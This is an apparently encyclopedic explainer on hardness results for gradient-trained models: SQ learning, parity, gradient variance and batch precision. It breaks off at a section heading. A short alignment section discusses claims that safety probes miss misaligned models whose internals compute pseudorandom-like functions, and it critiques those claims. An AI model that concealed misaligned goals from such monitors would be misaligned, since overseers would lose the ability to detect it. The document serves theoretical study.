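# Computational hardness arguments about what gradient-trained language models can learn

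## What a hardness result about learning claims

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a machine can learn from data, and how much time and how many examples this takes. Many of its best-known theorems are negative. A hardness result proves that a given kind of learner lacks enough of some resource (time, examples, layers of a network) to succeed on a given family of tasks. Theorists have applied such proofs to large language models. Some concern the training method, some concern the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, and a few cover any efficient learner. A related theorem, statistical rather than computational, shows that a language model whose probabilities match its training text must state some falsehoods.

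### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) sets out the mathematics of training. The first stage, pretraining, is a search for weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that make the training text as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of a loss over every position in the text. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100.

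Nobody knows how to solve for the best weights directly, so developers start from random weights and improve them in small steps, using stochastic gradient descent or a refinement of it. At each step, they draw a mini-batch of text and compute the gradient of the loss, averaged over the mini-batch. The gradient gives how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. They then move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − ηg, where g is the averaged gradient and η is a small step size.

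*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training a network with 552 billion weights in its main body on 45 trillion tokens. With batches of 100.6 million tokens, that takes about 447,000 updates. Each update depends on its batch only through an average, and several hardness proofs rely on this property.

Pretraining produces a base model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning together with distillation from teacher models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score represents human preferences, as Baptista and colleagues describe, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. All these stages use gradient descent,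 but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training sequences, so a theorem about learning from a fixed source of examples does not automatically apply.

### Parity, and four ways to fail at a task

Parity functions appear throughout this subject. A parity has a hidden subset of the input bits, and its value is 1 if the number of ones among those bits is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, suppose the input has five bits and the hidden subset is the first, third and fourth. On the input 10110, those three bits are all 1, so the value is 1. Flipping the second bit doesn't change the value, because that bit is outside the subset. Flipping the fourth bit instead gives 10100, where the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the value is 0. The learner must work out from labelled examples which of the 32 possible subsets is in use. A parity whose subset contains k bits is called k-sparse,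 so this one is 3-sparse.

A model may fail at such a task because of limited *expressivity*, meaning that no setting of its weights computes the function. For example, a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, cannot compute the parity of two bits. It would have to output 1 on 10 and 01, which requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and 0 on 00 and 11, which requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b, and −b is at least zero, which contradicts the last condition. More data or longer training cannot fix this without a change to the architecture, such as adding a second layer.

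The obstacle may instead be *statistical*, meaning that the data do not determine the answer. Suppose the fifth bit is 0 in every training example of the five-bit parity. Then the subsets {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 4, 5} fit the data equally well, and even a learner with unlimited computing power could only guess between them. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) criticizes research on what transformers can express for doing little to address whether the available data identify the function.

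Even when suitable weights exist and data is plentiful, finding the weights is still a computational problem. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates a classic theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a tiny network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit. It is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify every example in a given labelled set correctly. A fast method that always worked would therefore give fast methods for a huge range of other problems for which no one has found one in decades of trying.

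*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that, under mild cryptographic assumptions, no efficient training method can always find the best-fitting weights. Networks of moderate size can represent any function a computer can calculate quickly, so a method that always found those weights could learn every such function, and the assumptions imply that no efficient method can do that.

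Finally, the training procedure in use may fail to find the solution even though an efficient method exists. This is a failure of *optimisation*. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a very simple example, a language in which every sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated, so the first symbol determines the rest. Transformers can provably represent this language for a vocabulary of any size, but as the vocabulary grew, training became increasingly sensitive to the step size, until no step size in the tested range worked.

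A failure of optimisation is easily mistaken for a limit on what a model can express. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on the parity of all the input bits. Several theories of transformer expressivity had predicted that the transformers would fail, and they did. With eight bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the *training* examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five attempts, where coin-flipping would score about 50%. Only 256 different eight-bit strings exist, so the data were ample and a short lookup table would have solved the task. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the barrier was mainly optimisation, and that the expressivity theories had made a correct prediction for the wrong reason. In the same experiments, detecting whether a graph contained a given edge looked unlearnable until they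 supplied a training signal for every edge instead of only for the final answer.

It is also a mistake to treat a proof that good weights exist as a prediction that training will find them. Haotian Ye, who with colleagues proved that writing out intermediate steps lets transformers handle harder problems, warned against this in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). Altabaa and colleagues found evidence that supports the warning. Across the seven theories they compared, predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy.

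### PAC learning and the worst case

A proof that something cannot be learned needs a definition of learning. The standard one is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives this version. Let H be a class of functions on strings of d bits. A learning algorithm receives random inputs from some probability distribution, each labelled with the value of a function h in H. The algorithm PAC-learns H if, for every h in H, every distribution and every error level ε between 0 and 1, it runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and, with high probability, outputs a function that disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. The output function need not belong to H.

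To meet this standard, an algorithm must succeed on every function in the family and every input distribution, so it fails if it is too slow or too inaccurate for even one function and distribution. Hardness in this sense is called *worst-case* hardness. *Average-case* hardness is the stronger claim that a typical function, drawn at random from the family, is hard to learn.

Many of the classic hardness results on neural networks are worst-case results, and Shamir notes that their proofs use rather artificial constructions, with input distributions crafted to encode another problem already believed to be hard. This partly explains why engineers routinely train neural networks successfully even though they are hard to train in theory, which is the discrepancy that *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) starts from.

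Shamir found that ruling out artificial inputs alone, or artificial target functions alone, does not remove the hardness. Even with smooth, natural inputs such as Gaussian ones, there are simple periodic functions for which the gradient carries almost no information about the target. And for each target in a class of simple networks, there is an input distribution on which a broad type of algorithm fails, including gradient descent after a common kind of preprocessing. So an explanation of why training works in practice probably has to make assumptions about inputs and targets together.

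Most hardness results are also *asymptotic*. They describe how the required resources grow with the input size n, but not how large they are at any particular n. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps eventually needs far more than one that takes n³, but at n = 5 it needs fewer (32 against 125). By n = 50 the figures are about 10¹⁵ and 125,000. Exponential growth can also be very slow at first. For example, 2 to the power n/1000 only reaches 2 when n is 1,000. For one fixed n, as Altabaa and colleagues point out, a large enough model may memorise a table of answers. The theorems concern a single model or method that must handle every input size.

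### A hard family with easy members

A family of functions can have no efficient learner even if every member anyone encounters is easy to learn. For example, there are about 10³⁰ parities of 100 bits, one for each subset of the bits. A statistical query learner receives only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. When inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the number of queries it needs to learn an arbitrary parity grows exponentially with the number of bits.

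Now suppose that the parities that occur in practice all involve just two bits. There are only 4,950 pairs, and the learner can query how often each pair's parity matches the label. The right pair matches every time and each wrong pair matches half the time, so even rough averages identify the right pair after at most 4,950 queries. The theorem about the whole family is still true, but it doesn't show that these two-bit parities are hard to learn.

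Real training shows a similar but less clear pattern. The small transformers that could not learn the parity of all their input bits did learn parities of a few fixed positions, although at each size of 64 or more inputs, at most one run in 25 succeeded. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022) fitted neural networks to data from other networks whose weights came from a natural random distribution. It attributes the apparent conflict between its good results and earlier intractability theorems to the fact that the theorems bound worst-case error, while its own analysis concerns expected error.

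A family with only one task is never hard to learn because, as Shamir observes, a "learner" could ignore the data and return the right function. Hardness results therefore have to concern families of more than one task or else restrict the algorithm.

### Questions to ask of a hardness result

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) asks which mathematical object each theory controls, under what assumptions, and what the theory leaves out. For hardness results, these become five more specific questions.

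- Which family of tasks does the theorem cover? All parities and two-bit parities are different families with very different costs.
- Which learner does it cover? Altabaa and colleagues first tested five pretrained language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and most tasks defeated them as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to the largest size tested. For gradient descent, Abbe and colleagues prove that even the numerical precision of the gradients can decide the matter.
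- Which resource runs out, and how quickly? It could be time, examples, queries or layers. Binghui Peng, who has proved several limits on transformers, told Quanta Magazine that larger models can solve much harder problems, but that scaling up the problems at the same time makes them hard again. A limit like that moves as models grow.
- What counts as failure? In some theorems the learner does no better than guessing. In others it merely gets some input wrong, which is compatible with being right 99.9% of the time.
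- Does the task of interest belong to the family?

The last question is skipped most often, and skipping it can invalidate an argument. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues announced a proof that producing human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the informal argument concerned the situations people face and how they behave in them, while the formal proof allowed the data to come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, presumably a highly structured one, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning will succeed.

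### Why the theorems matter for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes the search for hard limits as a primary line of theoretical work on alignment. Some people find these limits reassuring. They reason that if learning human-like behaviour is intractable, there is less to fear from AI that matches people, and that if a transformer cannot do long calculations without writing down the steps, overseers can read them. Others take the limits as warnings. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents complexity barriers as a proof that alignment is logically impossible, under headings such as "Can't Find It" and "Can't Check It".

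The questions above apply to both uses, and a warning has to answer them even if it errs on the side of caution. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), on the limits of detecting misaligned models from their internal activity, calls it a critical vulnerability to dismiss hardness results as mere worst cases. This is partly right, because the paper's example is pseudorandom functions, which efficient observers cannot tell from random noise, and these are hard on average as well as in the worst case. But the argument also needs real models to end up computing something of that kind, and the paper claims that training for coherence pushes them towards it. The hardness of pseudorandom functions is no evidence for this claim, which is an empirical one about training.

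## Why gradients reveal almost nothing about a hidden parity

When a model is trained on a hidden parity, the gradients averaged over each batch are almost the same whichever subset of bits defines the parity, so they provide almost no information about which subset is correct. The short proof uses a model of learning that Michael Kearns originally devised to study learning from data with some wrong labels.

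### Learning from averages alone

A single wrong label can ruin an algorithm that reacts to individual examples, but it barely changes an average over thousands of them. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, therefore defined the *statistical query* (SQ) model, in which the learner works only with averages. The learner submits a query, which consists of a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and a tolerance τ. An oracle replies with an estimate of how often random labelled examples have the property, with an error of at most τ. For example, if the property is "the third bit is 1 and the label is 1", the true frequency is 0.25 and τ is 0.01, then any reply from 0.24 to 0.26 is valid. Hardness proofs assume that the oracle gives the least helpful valid reply.

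An SQ learner is efficient if the number of queries, the time to evaluate each one and 1/τ all grow at most polynomially. The condition on τ is included because a smaller tolerance requires more data. Someone with real examples can answer a query by averaging over m of them, and the error shrinks like 1/√m. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore requires about 10,000 examples, and a tolerance of 0.001 requires about a million. Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, describes the tolerance as roughly corresponding to the number of samples.

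Kearns showed how to convert any efficient SQ learner into one that tolerates random label errors at any rate below one half. He also found that practically every class of functions with a known efficient PAC learner has an efficient SQ learner, with the notable exception of parity.

### A gradient is a set of statistical queries

The gradient for one weight w in a network is the average of ∂ℓ/∂w over a batch of B examples, where ℓ is the loss on a single example. With the weights fixed, ∂ℓ/∂w is a function of the labelled example, so the gradient estimates that function's average over all examples. A statistical query returns the same kind of estimate, but for a function whose values are yes or no. Allowing a range of values makes no difference to the theory once they are scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

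A network with N weights that trains for T steps thus makes N × T queries, each with a tolerance of roughly 1/√B after scaling. Later queries depend on earlier replies, because the weights have moved in between, and the SQ model permits this. With 100 million independent examples in a batch, about the number of tokens in one of DeepSeek's batches, the tolerance would be around one ten-thousandth. (Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real figure is worse.)

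Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, notes that a statistical query (SQ) oracle can also support many other standard methods, including support vector machines, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. But he adds that stochastic gradient descent is technically not an SQ algorithm, although a noisy variant of it is. An SQ oracle's errors can be chosen by an adversary, whereas the errors in a real batch are random, and a batch of one example involves no averaging. Small batches, precise arithmetic and reuse of examples can take gradient training past the SQ limit, as the next section explains.

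### Why one query tests so few parities

We can write the label as +1 when the number of ones in the hidden subset is even and −1 when it is odd. The correlation of two functions is the average of their product over random inputs. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree half the time.

Any two different parities have correlation exactly zero when the inputs are uniformly random. When the two parities are multiplied, any bit that belongs to both subsets cancels, so the product is the parity of the bits that belong to just one of the subsets. There is at least one such bit because the subsets differ, and flipping it changes the product's sign. The inputs therefore form pairs in which one input gives a product of +1 and the other gives −1, so the product averages to zero. For the subsets {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3}, the product depends on the fourth bit alone.

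A partly correct guess at the hidden subset predicts the label no better than a guess with none of the right bits. If the hidden subset is {1, 3, 4}, the parity of bits 1 and 3 matches the label on half of all inputs, and so does the parity of bits 2 and 5.

So far this concerns learners that guess parities, but a query can involve any function at all. Reyzin gives a decomposition, due to Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman, that handles the general case. For a label y of +1 or −1, every query function q(x, y) equals

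½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + y · ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

The first part doesn't involve the label, so it carries no information about the target. The learner can find out about the target only from the correlation between the label and h(x) = ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)], a function with values between −1 and 1.

Now let a₁, a₂, and so on be the correlations of h with each of the 2^d parities on d bits. Subtract from h the sum of all the parities, each multiplied by its own correlation, and take the average square of what remains. An average of squares cannot be negative. When it is multiplied out, the products of different parities vanish, because their correlations are zero, and this leaves

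0 ≤ (average of h²) − (a₁² + a₂² + …).

Since h lies between −1 and 1, the average of h² is at most 1. So the squared correlations of one query with all the candidates add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² candidates can have a correlation of size τ or more.

With 30 bits there are 1,073,741,824 candidate parities. A query with tolerance 0.01 can correlate noticeably with at most 10,000 of them. If the oracle answers every query as though the correlation were zero, each reply rules out at most 10,000 candidates, so the learner needs at least 107,375 queries to get down to one. A network with a million weights makes a million queries at every step, but the minimum of 107,375 assumes perfectly chosen queries, each testing parities that no earlier query tested, and random starting weights don't ensure that. For 100 bits, the same calculation gives more than 10²⁶ queries.

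Tightening the tolerance doesn't help much. A query with tolerance τ can rule out up to 1/τ² candidates but takes about 1/τ² examples to answer, so the learner needs roughly one example per candidate at any tolerance. Reyzin cites a theorem by Ke Yang that when queries are answered by averaging over fresh examples, the total number of examples a learner needs is at least proportional to the number of uncorrelated candidates.

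### SQ dimension

The argument works for any family with many nearly uncorrelated members, and the *SQ dimension* measures how many there are. It is the largest number D such that the family contains D functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/D in absolute value. The parities on n bits have SQ dimension 2ⁿ.

Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 1994 that a learner with a tolerance of at least τ needs at least (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries to output any function whose correlation with the target reaches τ. Reyzin presents a short proof by Balázs Szörényi, which follows the calculation above but allows for slightly nonzero correlations. Setting τ to D^(−1/3) gives a bound of (D^(1/3) − 1)/2. For parities on 90 bits, the bound is 537 million queries with a tolerance of about one billionth, and answering a single query to that accuracy takes about 10¹⁸ examples. The bound is not limited to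 strings of bits, and *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) uses essentially the same result for functions of Gaussian inputs.

A family of functions that contains many parities is at least as hard to learn as those parities. Reyzin shows that a decision tree with seven nodes can compute the parity of three bits, and in general that a tree with about n nodes can compute a parity of log n bits. There are so many ways to choose those bits that the SQ dimension of decision trees grows faster than any polynomial. Simple finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states, have exponential SQ dimension because an automaton with 2n + 1 states can compute any parity of n bits. Many individual trees and automata are still easy to learn.

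In his own proof, Kearns instead fixed a query and bounded how much its true answer varies when the target is a random parity. For n bits, the variance is at most 1/2^(n+2). For 30 bits, changing the target therefore typically moves the answer by about 0.000015. If the tolerance is 0.001, an oracle can reply with the average answer over all parities, which is valid for all but about one in 4,300 of them. After any polynomial number of such replies, most parities are still consistent with the replies. The proof needs no unproven assumption about what computers can do quickly, because the replies don't contain enough information to identify the target.

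### The variance of the gradient

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) applied this idea to gradients in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. They fixed the weights at some setting w and considered the exact gradient, averaged over every possible input. They measured how much this gradient changes with the target by its variance, which is the average squared distance between the gradient for a random target and the mean gradient over all targets.

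The theorem makes three assumptions. The candidate targets form a set H of functions with average square at most 1 and zero correlation with each other. The derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights have a total average square of at most G². And the loss is either the squared error or a classification loss whose slope never exceeds 1, which includes the −log p loss when there are two possible labels. Then

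variance of the gradient ≤ G² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of candidates.

To prove this for the squared error, let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) the list of its derivatives, one for each weight. The gradient of ½(p − h)² is the average of (p − h)g, which is the average of pg minus the average of hg. Only the second average depends on the target h, and its entry for each weight is the correlation between h and the derivative for that weight. By the inequality above, the squared correlations of that derivative with all the candidates add up to at most its average square. Dividing by the number of candidates and adding up over the weights gives the bound G²/|H|.

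This argument makes no assumptions about the number of layers or how they connect. A larger network may have a larger G, but a larger G also increases the random noise in the gradient.

### Thirty bits

For a random parity on 30 bits, the bound is G² divided by 2³⁰, or about one billionth of G². Real training estimates the gradient from a sample, which adds noise. Early in training, when the outputs are near zero, the gradient from one example has a noise variance of about G², and averaging over B examples reduces it to G²/B. The noise variance falls to the size of the bound only when B is about 2³⁰. Training would therefore need roughly a billion examples, in one batch or spread over many small steps, before the part of the gradient that depends on the target stood out.

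Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools for solving simultaneous equations, can find a hidden subset of 30 bits from little more than 30 examples. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Each labelled example then gives one equation, because the sum of the vᵢ over the positions where the input has a 1 is odd if the label is 1 and even if the label is 0. Take three bits and the examples 110 → 1, 111 → 0 and 011 → 1. In the first example v₁ + v₂ is odd, and in the second v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is even, so v₃ is 1. In the third v₂ + v₃ is odd, so v₂ is 0, and v₁ is therefore 1. The hidden subset is {1, 3}. With 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%, and the arithmetic takes tens of thousands of elementary operations.

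Elimination succeeds because it combines particular examples exactly, which averaging makes impossible. Reyzin names only a few other techniques, such as hashing, that have no SQ counterpart. Queries about small groups of examples are not enough to learn parities either. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) proved in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if queries about groups of up to about log n examples suffice to learn a family, then ordinary queries suffice to do better than guessing on it. Because elimination is exact, it fails when a few wrong labels make the equations inconsistent. Cryptographers rely on the belief that learning parities from noisy labels is hard for every efficient algorithm.

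Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this experimentally. They drew a random subset of d bits and trained a network to predict its parity, using one hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to represent any parity of those bits. As d increased, the accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell, and around d = 30 the network did no better than random guessing in any reasonable time. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) reports a similar experiment with images of a 13-by-13 grid, where each square was black or white at random and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers fitted its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed about 180 of those images to learn the parity.

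The theorem concerns a target drawn at random from a billion, but Abbe and Sandon argue that it also applies when a developer trains on one particular target. Random starting weights treat all input positions alike, so a network has the same chance of learning one particular parity of 15 bits out of 30 as of learning one chosen at random from the 155,117,520 parities of that size.

They also note that a tiny variance at each fixed setting of the weights makes failure very plausible but does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails, because gradients on individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity. They closed this gap for noisy gradient descent. If each step adds random noise with a variance of at least 2^(−n/10), then fewer than 2^(n/10) steps on a network of polynomial size will not learn parities of n bits, once n is large enough. The theorem is a loose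 guide to practice, since at n = 30 it would cover fewer than eight steps.

### Parities of a few bits

If the hidden parity is known to be k-sparse, there are far fewer candidates. Abbe and Sandon measure the difficulty by *cross-predictability*, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn independently. Two random k-sparse parities have correlation 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is 1 divided by the number of possible subsets, which grows like n^k for fixed k.

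| Hidden subset | Candidates | Fewest examples that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 bits | 19,600 | 15 |
| 6 of 50 bits | 15,890,700 | 24 |
| Any subset of 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 | 30 |
| Any subset of 50 bits | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 50 |

The last column follows because each label supplies at most one bit of information. In the sparse cases, a small number of examples is enough to determine the subset, and the difficulty is in searching for it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states the SQ limit for this problem. With constant noise in its gradients, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of computational steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. This is manageable for three bits out of 50, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits out of 1,000.

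Barak and colleagues found that ordinary training gets close to this limit. They trained small networks in fifteen configurations on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one step size. Transformers also learned these parities, but needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n that depended on k, even though the networks were given no information that the parity was sparse.

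In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then shot up. Several observations suggest that training was not wandering at random until it hit on the right subset. A random search would sometimes find the subset early, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights but received different data finished at similar times. Making the network wider eventually stopped speeding up training, whereas a wider random search would keep getting faster.

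A single unit whose weights all start at 1 illustrates what happens instead. It adds up its inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Apart from its sign, the gradient for each weight is the average of the label times that weight's input, over the cases where the total is positive. Multiplying the label by an input in the hidden subset cancels that input and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by any other input gives a parity of k + 1 bits. For even k, the smaller parity correlates slightly more with whether the total is positive, so the gradient pushes the weights on the relevant bits slightly more strongly.

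The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For four bits out of about 50, that is roughly 125,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Each small step adds a little to the difference, and the loss hardly changes until the relevant weights dominate. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and saw steady progress while the loss was nearly flat, in a pattern that training on random labels did not produce. For a simplified network, they proved that almost all of the training time passes before the error drops below 49%.

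These results fit the lower bound, but they come from small problems. The measured exponent of n got worse as n grew, so training may not stay this close to the limit on large problems.

### From parities to pairwise independence

Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, extended the variance bound to families whose functions may be correlated, provided the family is *almost pairwise independent*. This means that if you fix two different inputs and draw the target at random, the two labels behave almost like independent random draws. Parities come very close to this, because a random parity produces the four possible pairs of labels equally often for any two different non-zero inputs.

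Takhanov bounds the gradient's variance by ε + e^(−E/2), multiplied by factors that depend on the smoothness of the network and the loss. Here ε measures how far the family is from pairwise independence, and E is the collision entropy of the inputs, which is minus the logarithm of the chance that two random inputs are identical. For uniform inputs of 30 bits, the second term is 2^(−15), or about 1 in 33,000. The older theorem gives one billionth for parities, so Takhanov's more general bound is much weaker in that case.

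The main application is *learning with errors*, a problem behind recent standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. The target multiplies an input vector of n whole numbers by a secret vector and keeps the remainder after division by q, and the learner receives these values with small errors added. With uniform inputs, Takhanov finds that the variance behaves like q^(1−n/2), which can be as small as 10^(−800) for the sizes used in practice, too small for simply training a network on input-output pairs to work.

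If the number of values each input entry can take falls from q to a, the bound becomes q·a^(−n/2), which is far larger when a is small. Recent attacks that train networks on this problem first process the data into inputs of low collision entropy, and Takhanov's analysis helps explain why that step matters. A larger bound allows a useful gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

Plain parity is just as sensitive to the input distribution. Suppose that each of 50 bits is 1 only a quarter of the time and the hidden subset has three bits. Each of those three bits then has a covariance of about 0.19 with the label, while every other bit has zero covariance, and a few hundred examples are enough to identify the three. The hardness proof relies on zero correlations that hold for uniformly random bits. Barak and colleagues cite several papers in which networks learn parities efficiently from less uniform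 inputs.

### Which tasks resemble a hidden parity

Gradient descent fails on parity because partial knowledge of the relevant bits is useless. Someone who knows 14 of the 15 relevant bits predicts the label no better than someone who knows none. In most tasks that people train networks on, partial knowledge helps. Abbe and Sandon give the example of recognising objects in photographs. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, and a random network is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel's being sky blue. Training can start from this weak correlation and improve on it. They offer this as a belief about images and sounds, not as a theorem, but it seems right, and ordinary prose is surely similar. A model that uses only the topic of a sentence will predict the next word better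 than one that uses nothing.

Codes and ciphers are the clearest contrasting tasks, because their designers try to remove these partial clues. Check digits, such as the last digit of an ISBN, are somewhat similar. If the other digits are random, a method that ignores even one of them can only guess the check digit. Abbe and Sandon also discuss examples from arithmetic.

Gradient training can also fail on a task with this structure when each part of the task is easy to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew images of a single straight line, sloping either up or down, which a network easily learns to tell apart. They then presented k images together and made the label the parity of the slopes, so that changing any one slope flips the label. Training on this label alone worked for one or two images and failed completely for three or more. They analysed an idealised version of the task and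 showed that the signal in the gradient shrinks exponentially with k. When they also supplied the slope of each line during training, the network quickly learned the task (see the section on intermediate steps).

No one knows how common parity-like searches are in real data. Barak and colleagues leave open whether language and programming tasks contain them as parts. If they do, a model should learn the small ones after a long flat stretch in the loss and the large ones not at all, and it would be hard to tell from the loss curve alone which kind a model was stuck on.

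## When gradient training gets past the statistical-query limit

Statistical query (SQ) lower bounds assume that errors in the replies to queries can hide the contribution of any single example. Real gradients need not have such errors. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can match any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination on parities, if the network is designed for that purpose.

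Large batches and added noise remove this power. Abbe and Sandon show that the error rate on a hidden function is then at least

½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4),

where m is the batch size, σ is the size of the noise, J is the total distance the gradients would move the weights if the labels were random, and CP is the cross-predictability of the family of targets. Suppose that J/σ is 1 and CP is negligible. With a million examples per batch, the error rate is at least 0.47, which is close to guessing. With one example per batch the formula gives −0.5, which rules nothing out.

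### Batch size and precision

Abbe and colleagues extended the result to larger batches and found that the outcome depends on the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ. Their model clips each gradient entry to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ, so k bits of precision correspond to ρ = 2^(−k).

- If bρ < 1/8, then for any algorithm that learns from examples there is a network that reaches practically the same accuracy through gradient training. If the algorithm is efficient, the network has polynomial size.
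- If bρ² > C log(Tp/δ), where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights and C a constant, then an SQ learner can match the training to within an error of δ. It makes Tp queries with a tolerance of ρ/8. For networks and training runs of polynomial size, the condition amounts to b being well above log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits.

For a batch of 1,000 examples, the first condition requires ρ to be below 1/8,000, which takes 13 bits (1/8,192). For a batch of 100.6 million, the number of tokens in one of DeepSeek's batches, it takes 30 bits.

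We can set C in the second condition using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. The condition becomes bρ² > 128 ln(2Tp/δ). For a run of DeepSeek's size, with 447,000 steps, 552 billion weights and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 5,800. Six-bit gradients easily meet this condition.

| Batch size | Bits | bρ | bρ² | What gradient training can match |
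|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.12 | 0.00001 | Any learner, with a suitable network |
| 1,000 | 6 | 16 | 0.24 | Not settled by the theorems |
| 100.6 million | 30 | 0.09 | below 10⁻⁹ | Any learner, with a suitable network |
| 100.6 million | 16 | 1,535 | 0.02 | Not settled by the theorems |
| 100.6 million | 6 | 1.6 million | 24,600 | SQ learners only |

These bit counts do not correspond to the number formats on a computer chip. The model uses a grid with uniform spacing ρ between −1 and 1, whereas the spacing of floating-point numbers shrinks as they approach zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring values just above 1 are 1/128 apart, while those near one millionth are about seven billionths apart. A format with few bits can therefore record a tiny gradient quite finely, but it can also lose a small term when adding it to a large one. The number format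 alone is not enough to identify which row of the table a real training run belongs to.

### Why the network has to be special

The proof of the first result uses training to read out individual examples. First, a gradient step can store the answer to a query in a weight. Suppose a model outputs 1 − w·q(x), where q(x) is 1 if the input has some property and 0 if not, and w starts at 0. The model then predicts 1 for every input, so only examples with the label 0 produce an error. Under the squared loss, the gradient is minus the share of the batch that has both the property and the label 0, and one step of size 1 sets w to that share.

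A precise enough estimate of this share gives an exact count. In a batch of four, the true share must be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a reply of 0.55 with a tolerance of 0.1 means the true share is 0.5, or two examples.

The network then uses such counts to extract one example, including its label, as a string of bits. It counts how many examples in the batch begin with a given prefix, and how many of those have a 1 in each later position. If several examples match, it extends the prefix by one bit, choosing 0 or 1 in proportion to the counts, and counts again on a new batch. When only one example matches, the counts give its remaining bits. The extracted example has the same distribution as a fresh one, and extracting it takes on the order of n steps. Other parts of the network store the extracted examples and run the desired algorithm on them.

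The starting weights have to contain all of this machinery, including a clock that tracks the step. Abbe and colleagues do not think that modern deep learning behaves like their construction. They also point out that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no particular network can learn everything that is learnable. They cite a result by Eran Malach and others that even a mild restriction, requiring the untrained network to output values near zero, can significantly change what gradient training can learn.

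The universality theorem is therefore little help in predicting what an ordinary network will learn from random starting weights. It mainly affects theorists, who must restrict the network, the starting weights or the precision to prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity.

### Using the same examples twice

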